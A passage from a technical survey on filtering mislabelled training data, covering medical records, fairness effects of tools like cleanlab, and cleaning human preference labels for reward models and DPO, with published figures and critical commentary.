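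A fully trained network is of little use for finding the images it has memorised. Feldman and Zhang trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100 and then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. Just 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The earlier layers had already placed the memorised images close to others with the same label. A filter that looks for unusual features in such a network would therefore rate most exceptions and most errors as equally normal.

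### Filtering hard patients in Brazilian health data

Rare cases are especially important in medicine. In *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare*, Valeriano, Kohan Marzagão and colleagues (2025) tested a filter on three sets of Brazilian records. The tasks were to predict which dengue patients would need a hospital bed, which requests for a specialist doctors would authorise, and which COVID patients would die or stay in hospital for more than 14 days.

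Valeriano and colleagues used cross-validation with seven learners, including random forests, a small neural network and logistic regression, to score how hard each training patient was to classify. They then removed the same share of the hardest patients from each class and trained a final model, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The final model gave no prediction when its confidence was below a threshold. They chose the share to remove and the threshold on validation data.

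The researchers trained the dengue model on 29,920 cases from 2023 and tested it on 14,345 cases from early 2024. They trained the COVID model on data from 1,432 patients at one São Paulo hospital and tested it on data from 185 patients at another. The requests for specialists all came from one source, and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets.

The table shows the effect of filtering when the model had to give a prediction for every patient. The accuracies are calculated from the published recall for each class and the class sizes. All figures are percentages.

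| Task | Hardest patients removed | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, filter | Average confidence, no filter | Average confidence, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue | 10 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 95.5 |
| Specialist requests | 35 | 70.7 | 69.8 | 60.0 | 94.9 |
| COVID | 30.6 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 93.6 |

The filter hardly changed accuracy on the new data or the random split, but it made the models much more confident. (The 60.0% is probably a misprint for 73.7%, the figure printed beside it for a different measure.) Without the filter, the COVID model's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. With the filter, its average confidence was 94%, but it was right about 70% of the time. Valeriano and colleagues calibrated the probabilities, but apparently on the filtered training data, which no longer included the hardest patients.

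They value the higher confidence because it lets the model answer more often. In the dengue test, with a confidence threshold of 94%, the unfiltered model gave a prediction for 25% of the patients who did not need a bed and 58% of those who did. After filtering, these figures rose to 80% and 90%. But lowering the threshold has a similar effect. With a threshold of 82% and no filter, the model answered for 70% and 83%, and it classified slightly more of those patients correctly in each class than the filtered model did (75.5% and 91.4%, against 73.2% and 90.1%).

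Valeriano and colleagues found that heavier filtering did worse on validation data from the first COVID hospital. They measured the F1 score averaged over the two classes, counting only patients for whom the model gave a prediction. With 10% of the training patients removed, the score came close to 0.8 at strict confidence thresholds. It stayed around 0.7 with 40% removed and around 0.65 with 50% removed. They had found in earlier work that removing hard patients can lower accuracy on test data and that gains do not always carry over to data from other sources.

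On their smaller benchmark data sets, chance variation can easily look like a gain. In a set of 205 heart patients, removing the hardest 0.6%, which is one or two people, appeared to raise test accuracy from 88% to 96%. The procedure also randomly discarded patients from the larger class to balance the two classes, which may explain the difference better than the filter does.

### Filtering the test data as well

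A more serious error is to filter the whole data set before splitting it into training and test parts. Suppose all 1,000 labels in a data set are correct and a detector predicts 80% of them. After the filter removes the other 200, a final learner that makes the same predictions as the detector scores 100% on any test set taken from the remaining 800, but it will be right about only 80% of new cases.

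*Detecting outliers in case-control cohorts for improving deep learning networks* seems to describe an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained networks to tell people with schizophrenia from healthy controls by their genes. They made three reduced versions of a dataset of 4,969 patients and 6,245 controls. All three left out 21 controls that looked misclassified, and two also left out 300 and 944 patients respectively, numbers that matched estimates of how often doctors misdiagnose schizophrenia. The researchers then appear to have split each version into training, validation and test sets. If so, a higher score on a reduced version may only mean that its test set was easier.

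The remedy is to set the test data aside before filtering and keep every example. If the test labels are also doubtful, someone can check them by hand, but dropping the examples a model gets wrong favours that model.

### Small classes and groups of people

Removing the same share from each class, as Valeriano and colleagues did, keeps a filter from deleting a small class altogether, but the final model can still neglect that class. For comparison, they also tried a filter that uses logistic regression to estimate how much each training patient raises the error on other patients. It removed 45% of each class in the COVID data. The final model's accuracy at the second hospital rose from about 70% to 73%, but it found only 32 of the 67 severe cases, down from 43.

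How varied a class is also affects which wrong labels a detector finds. *Reliability-enhanced data cleaning in biomedical machine learning using inductive conformal prediction* reports an experiment on sorting papers by whether they concern drug-induced liver injury. The papers on liver injury are much alike, while the others range from vaccines to neurology. The detector tended to find liver papers labelled "irrelevant" more easily than irrelevant papers labelled as liver papers. When more than half of the labels were wrong, its corrections could add errors.

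In *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) ran cleanlab with logistic regression as the detector on five data sets about income, credit and heart disease, and compared groups by sex, race and age. In most cases it flagged a larger share of the privileged group, even though disadvantaged groups' records are often worse.

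Guha and colleagues offer two explanations: label errors may be equally common in all groups, or the detector may find mainly the kinds of error typical of the majority. Their data cannot show which is right because the true labels are unknown. *Data quality dimensions for fair AI* (2023) also points out that Cleanlab assumes class-dependent noise, so Cleanlab does not account for a group whose labels are wrong more often.

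They then reversed the flagged training labels and left the test labels alone. Accuracy improved in most cases, but the effect on fairness depended on the measure. *Equal opportunity*, which compares recall between groups, usually improved, while *predictive parity*, which compares precision, usually got worse. In lending, recall is the share of people who would repay a loan who get one, and precision is the share of people who get a loan who repay it. Guha and colleagues kept every record, so their results do not show what removing the flagged records would have done.

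They built their experiments on the *CleanML* code and found a bug in it that sometimes matched results to the wrong cleaning method. The *CleanML* researchers have since fixed the bug, but it may have affected some of their published figures.

### When the errors concentrate in one group

Errors that fall mostly on one group do more harm than the same number spread at random. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) tested 22 kinds of model on 15 tabular data sets. The best models lost little accuracy with up to 40% random errors. Robust-GBDT, a tree-based model built to tolerate noise, averaged 85.4% on clean data and 84.3% with 30% to 40% of the labels flipped. Flipping 30% of the labels in one subgroup of each data set, such as poor patients, changed about 7% of all labels and reduced the AUC of a ResNet by 4.4% on average.

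They did not test filters, but a small example shows why filters fail on such errors. Suppose 60 of 100 poor patients with similar features have high blood pressure, and 30% of those 60 are labelled "healthy" because nobody diagnosed them. Then 42 patients are labelled "ill" and 58 "healthy", so a detector that follows the majority predicts "healthy" for all 100. The filter removes the 42 sick patients with correct labels and keeps the 18 with wrong ones.

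Even a perfect filter would change the balance between groups whose labels are wrong at different rates. *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Tjandra and Wiens, 2023) gives the example of heart disease, which doctors are more likely to miss in women. If 10% of the labels for 1,000 men and 30% of the labels for 1,000 women were wrong, removing exactly the mislabelled examples would leave 900 men and 700 women, reducing the women's share of the data from 50% to 44%.

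Tjandra and Wiens keep every patient and use two weights. One is the estimated probability that the patient's label is correct. The other is the same for everyone in a group and equals 1 / (1 − r), where r is the group's estimated share of wrong labels. In the example, the men's weight of 1/0.9 and the women's of 1/0.7 bring each group back to a total weight of 1,000. But the group weight cannot restore the weight of correctly labelled exceptions. If the estimate treats women with unusual symptoms as mislabelled, the extra weight goes mostly to women with typical symptoms.

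### Consensus, human review and trusted labels

A consensus filter removes far fewer correct examples than a single detector does, but the correct examples it is most likely to remove are exceptions. When an example is near the boundary between classes, at least one detector often accepts its label. All the detectors reject the label of an exception such as the woman with the rash, just as all nine of Smith and Martinez's learners rejected the correct labels of three contact-lens patients. Using different networks would not change this much. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found a large overlap between the images that four network designs memorised.

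People can separate exceptions from errors if they have information that the detector lacks. A doctor who reads the woman's notes or examines her hands can tell whether her label is correct, but one who sees only the protein level and the word "rash" has no more information than the detector. The time this checking takes depends on how many examples the filter flags. Northcutt's experts spent about a minute on each ImageNet image. At that speed, checking the 32% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images with a memorisation of at least 0.3 would take about 6,800 hours.

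Checking a random sample of the removed examples takes much less work and may be enough to decide whether to use the filter. If 70 of 100 sampled labels are correct, the true share among all the removed examples is probably between 61% and 79%. *Impact of annotation imperfections and auto-curation for deep learning-based organ-at-risk segmentation* describes a study design that includes this check. The labels are outlines, on scans, of organs that radiotherapy should spare. The researchers compared automatic with random removal at rates of up to 90%, and they reviewed a random sample of the removed cases because removal may exclude informative ones.

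George and colleagues used a small set of trusted labels to choose how many examples to remove, and in their experiments filtering usually helped only with such a set. Tjandra and Wiens use one to learn which labels are wrong. Clinicians review the charts of some patients, and a network learns from these to predict whether a recorded label is correct. The main model then trains on all the patients with the weights described above. In a test on intensive-care records with added label errors, the method scored 0.84 on a measure that combines AUC with fairness between groups, against 0.81 for the next best method. Tjandra and Wiens expect it to work best when the trusted patients are representative, and warn that it may not help groups underrepresented among them.

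The loss of rare types is even harder to detect. If one patient in 1,000 has the rare form of the disease, a random sample of 300 trusted patients has a 74% chance of containing none of them. Accuracy on that sample would then stay the same even if the filter had deleted every such patient from the training data. Taking some of the trusted examples from those the filter flagged, separately for each class and group, would make the sample much more likely to include some exceptions. The remaining trusted examples still need to be a random sample, because accuracy on flagged cases is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary patients.

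## Filtering human preference labels for language models

In the earlier cases, every example had a true class, at least in principle. Chatbot developers also train on labels that record which of two answers a person preferred, and it is doubtful that these comparisons have a true class.

A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, a *reward model*, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, learns to score any answer. If d is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one, the reward model's probability for the person's choice is

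P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A score gap of 0 gives P = 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to raise P. The language model then learns by trial and error to write answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original outputs. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

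### Disagreement without error

People often disagree about which answer is better. For *PADMÉ* (2026), a set of comparisons for testing programs that evaluate AI agents, three people judged each of 150 pairs and rated how sure they were. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.55 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.27 on the rest. If they picked the two answers about equally often, two of them agreed on average on roughly 77% of the pairs where all three were certain and 64% of the others.

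If one answer were always better and two people made mistakes independently and equally often, 64% agreement would mean that each is wrong about 24% of the time. But often neither answer is clearly better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) sorted disagreements by cause and found that most came from vague tasks or differences in style. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), annotators could select several answers, and they most often selected more than one. Some of the variation is inconsistency, though. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in one data set where the same person scored the same answer to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart on different occasions.

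### Ten reward models judge their own training data

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of about 170,000 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Each model saw the same pairs in a different random order. They then computed the gap d for every pair under each model. The mean of the ten gaps measures how strongly the models support the human choice, and the standard deviation measures how much they differ.

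For about a quarter of the training pairs, the mean was below zero, so on average the models preferred the answer that the person had rejected, even though they had trained on that choice. One such pair, about how to study for a test, had a mean of −5.86. The mean was 0.003 for two almost identical replies about a running routine, and 9.16 for a pair in which the person chose a refusal to reveal a singer's home address over an answer that gave one. The standard deviation was less useful for finding errors because it was high for both the best-supported and the worst-supported choices.

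Wang and colleagues compared the human labels on held-out pairs with labels from GPT-4. The two agreed on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest means, 54% of the pairs with means near zero, and 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest means.

They then sorted the training pairs by mean, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing on the validation pairs, and models trained on the next two were right about half the time. Models trained on the other six groups were useful, though the highest group did not produce the best one.

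The result for the lowest groups could arise even if every label were correct, as with the model trained only on flagged Google Play apps, so it does not prove that the labels are wrong. The comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence, unless GPT-4 and the reward models have the same preferences.

### Removing, flipping and softening

Wang and colleagues tested removal by training on growing subsets of the data. When they started with the pairs that had the lowest means, they needed a large amount of good data to overcome the harm. When they started with the highest means and left out the apparently wrong pairs, validation accuracy did not decline during training.

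Flipping the labels of the lowest 20% turned harmful pairs into useful ones. Softening a label changes the target probability from 100% to, say, 90%. The loss is then lowest when the two responses' scores differ by 2.2, so training does not push them further apart. Flipping and softening both reduced the harm from the lowest 10%. Softening also helped with the highest 10%, which the model otherwise fitted very quickly by learning superficial patterns.

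On the full training set, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with four variants built from flipping, softening and a *margin*, which requires larger reward gaps on well-supported pairs. Ordinary training and the margin alone did best on the original human validation labels. On GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where GPT-4 and the human labels agreed, those two fluctuated a lot, while flipping and softening gave steadier results. Wang and colleagues concluded that ordinary training overfits the noise in the human labels. Another possible explanation is that flipping made the reward model agree more with GPT-4 and less with people.

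GPT-4 also judged the language models trained with these reward models. All four variants clearly improved the answers to harmful prompts and improved answers to ordinary requests by less. In this kind of comparison, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 91% of the time, almost as often as the humans agreed with each other (93%).

### Thirteen cleaning methods

Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways to clean preference data in *Clean First, Align Later*. They trained the language model Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset, then scored its answers with a reward model that had not been used in the cleaning. The table gives the average score for some of the methods. Anthropic-HH is the HH-RLHF data, UltraFeedback has labels from GPT-4, and the other two datasets rely at least partly on human labels.

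| Detector | Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Eight reward models trained on the same data | remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Six public reward models, consensus | remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Six public reward models, majority | remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
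| Six public reward models, majority | flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of six outside reward models rejected gave the highest score on all four data sets. Filtering with the eight models trained on the same data they were used to filter, much like those of Wang and colleagues, helped little. On UltraFeedback, it lowered the score whether it removed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs.

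With four other base models, the majority filter lowered the score in five of 16 comparisons, all on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. With CPO, an alternative to DPO, it lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.92 to 4.31. The consensus result on PKU-SafeRLHF is hard to explain. The consensus filter removes only pairs that the majority filter also removes, yet it halved the score while the majority filter raised it by a third. The published scores have no error bars, so part of the difference may be variation between training runs.

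Yeh and Li did not compare the filters with random removal, which matters because removing data can help even when the choice of what to remove has nothing to do with wrong labels. One of their other methods ignores the labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts that cover the most topics and tasks. On Anthropic-HH, which has 160,800 training pairs, it raised the score from 6.00 to 6.72.

Yeh and Li also read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority filter had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, which flipping the label cannot fix. This may be why removing flagged pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels.

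### Filters that learn from checked labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, got better results from flipping. Human annotators, who could use search engines and other tools, checked a sample of pairs. Several language models then judged similar pairs, with the human decisions as examples to follow. After eight rounds, Liu and colleagues had collected about a million pairs, and they compared reward models trained on different versions of the data by average score on a set of benchmarks:

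| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All pairs as collected | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| The same, with rejected pairs flipped and added | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, with rejected pairs flipped and added | 83.0 |

Filtering gained two points without human guidance and almost seven with it, and flipping labels with guidance added another four. This study also has no random-removal control, but the score for the unfiltered data stayed between 70.0 and 72.5 as the data grew from round to round. Random removal would probably have changed the score little, so most of the gain from human guidance seems to come from which pairs the filter kept.

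Flipping labels works only if the detector is usually right. Liu and colleagues asked people to judge samples of the pairs that different detectors would keep or flip. People agreed with only 57% and 61% of the flips chosen by two older public reward models, so about two in five of those flips would have replaced a good label with a bad one. They agreed with 92% of the flips chosen by two models from the human-guided process.

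### Weights and added errors

*PORT* (2026) describes three kinds of defence for DPO: softening labels, removing pairs that an existing reward model scores poorly, and giving doubtful pairs less weight. *RE-PO* (2025) uses weighting. In one of its examples, the prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14, and the preferred answer gave the right number followed by a long stretch of irrelevant text. The method gave this label a weight of about 0.04.

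Weighting can do harm when the labels are good. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model wrote rules for prioritising health workers. Without added noise, plain DPO scored 55.0, while two methods designed to resist noise scored 40.0 and 35.3. *PLC-DPO* (2026) can instead treat a pair as reversed or as having no better answer, which suits near-identical replies better than a low weight does.

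Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used cleanlab to estimate the share of wrong labels in five data sets. The estimates were 1% to 6% for three of them, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, another set of human preferences. If 48% of two-class labels were really wrong, the labels would be barely better than random. More likely, the detector could not predict them. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 examples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice its number of training pairs, so they apparently judged each answer on its own. But whether an answer is preferred also depends on how good the alternative is.

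They then flipped labels in the three cleaner data sets and trained small reward models on features from an existing reward model. On HelpSteer, Co-teaching reduced the squared error on unaltered test labels only from 0.083 to 0.080, while their own method reduced it to 0.063. Their method compares each label with the predictions for answers of similar meaning and leaves out the labels that fit worst. A language model trained with the resulting reward model scored slightly higher on a safety test, at 0.745 against 0.727. They compared their method with 15 others and with unfiltered training, but not with random removal.

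### Detectors with the same taste

Suppose that 1,000 pairs each contain a long and a short answer of similar quality, and that people prefer the long one in 700. A reward model trained on all the pairs scores long answers about 0.85 higher, which gives them a 70% chance of winning. Every detector trained on such data predicts "long", so a filter deletes the 300 labels that favour the short answer, although none of them is a mistake. When the reward model is retrained on the other 700, it can always lower its loss by widening the gap, and the language model learns that longer is always better. Flipping the 300 labels has the same effect.

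Real detectors share some biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language models used as judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time, and traced such preferences to the training data. According to Liu and colleagues, 16 of the 20 best models on a popular reward-model leaderboard shared a base model or had very similar training data. Yeh and Li took their six voters from that leaderboard, and Liu and colleagues tested four of them on pairs whose answers differ in style as well as quality. The four picked the better answer 80% to 92% of the time when it also had the more attractive style, but only 42% to 56% of the time when the worse answer did. Each of these voters would therefore reject about half of the labels in which a person rightly chose a plain answer over a polished one.

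No published experiment seems to have measured directly how many human choices a filter deletes because they contradict its detectors' taste. Several come close:

- Liu and colleagues tested whether their filter amplified bias. Combining the two older reward models agreed with people no better than the stronger one alone, which suggests that they made many of the same mistakes. The test measured overall agreement and did not separate long answers from short ones.
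- In *PADMÉ*, filtering by language-model judges raised the agreement among the labels, but the people had been about as sure of the pairs that the judges removed as of those they kept.
- *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared ways of handling disagreement between annotators. Training on all the ratings reduced a model's toxicity score by 0.242, picking ratings at random by 0.146, and requiring full consensus by only 0.039. Consensus probably also left less data to train on, which may explain part of the difference.

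A direct test would take little work. Researchers could compare how often people chose the longer answer in the original data, in the filtered data, and after removing the same number of pairs at random. If the longer answer's share rose only after filtering, they could ask new annotators to judge the deleted pairs.

A detector can also be chosen to find a particular kind of error. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for labels that favoured length over quality. They flipped 6.6% of 15,000 labels towards the longer answer, then estimated how much each training pair raised a reward model's loss on validation pairs in which people had preferred a short, helpful answer. This method detected the flipped labels better than GPT-4o did. In the original data, people judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. With a validation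 set of long, helpful answers, the method would have flagged different pairs.

Correcting for length can also make a reward model worse, because people sometimes have good reason to prefer the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which balancing the lengths in the training data made a reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.
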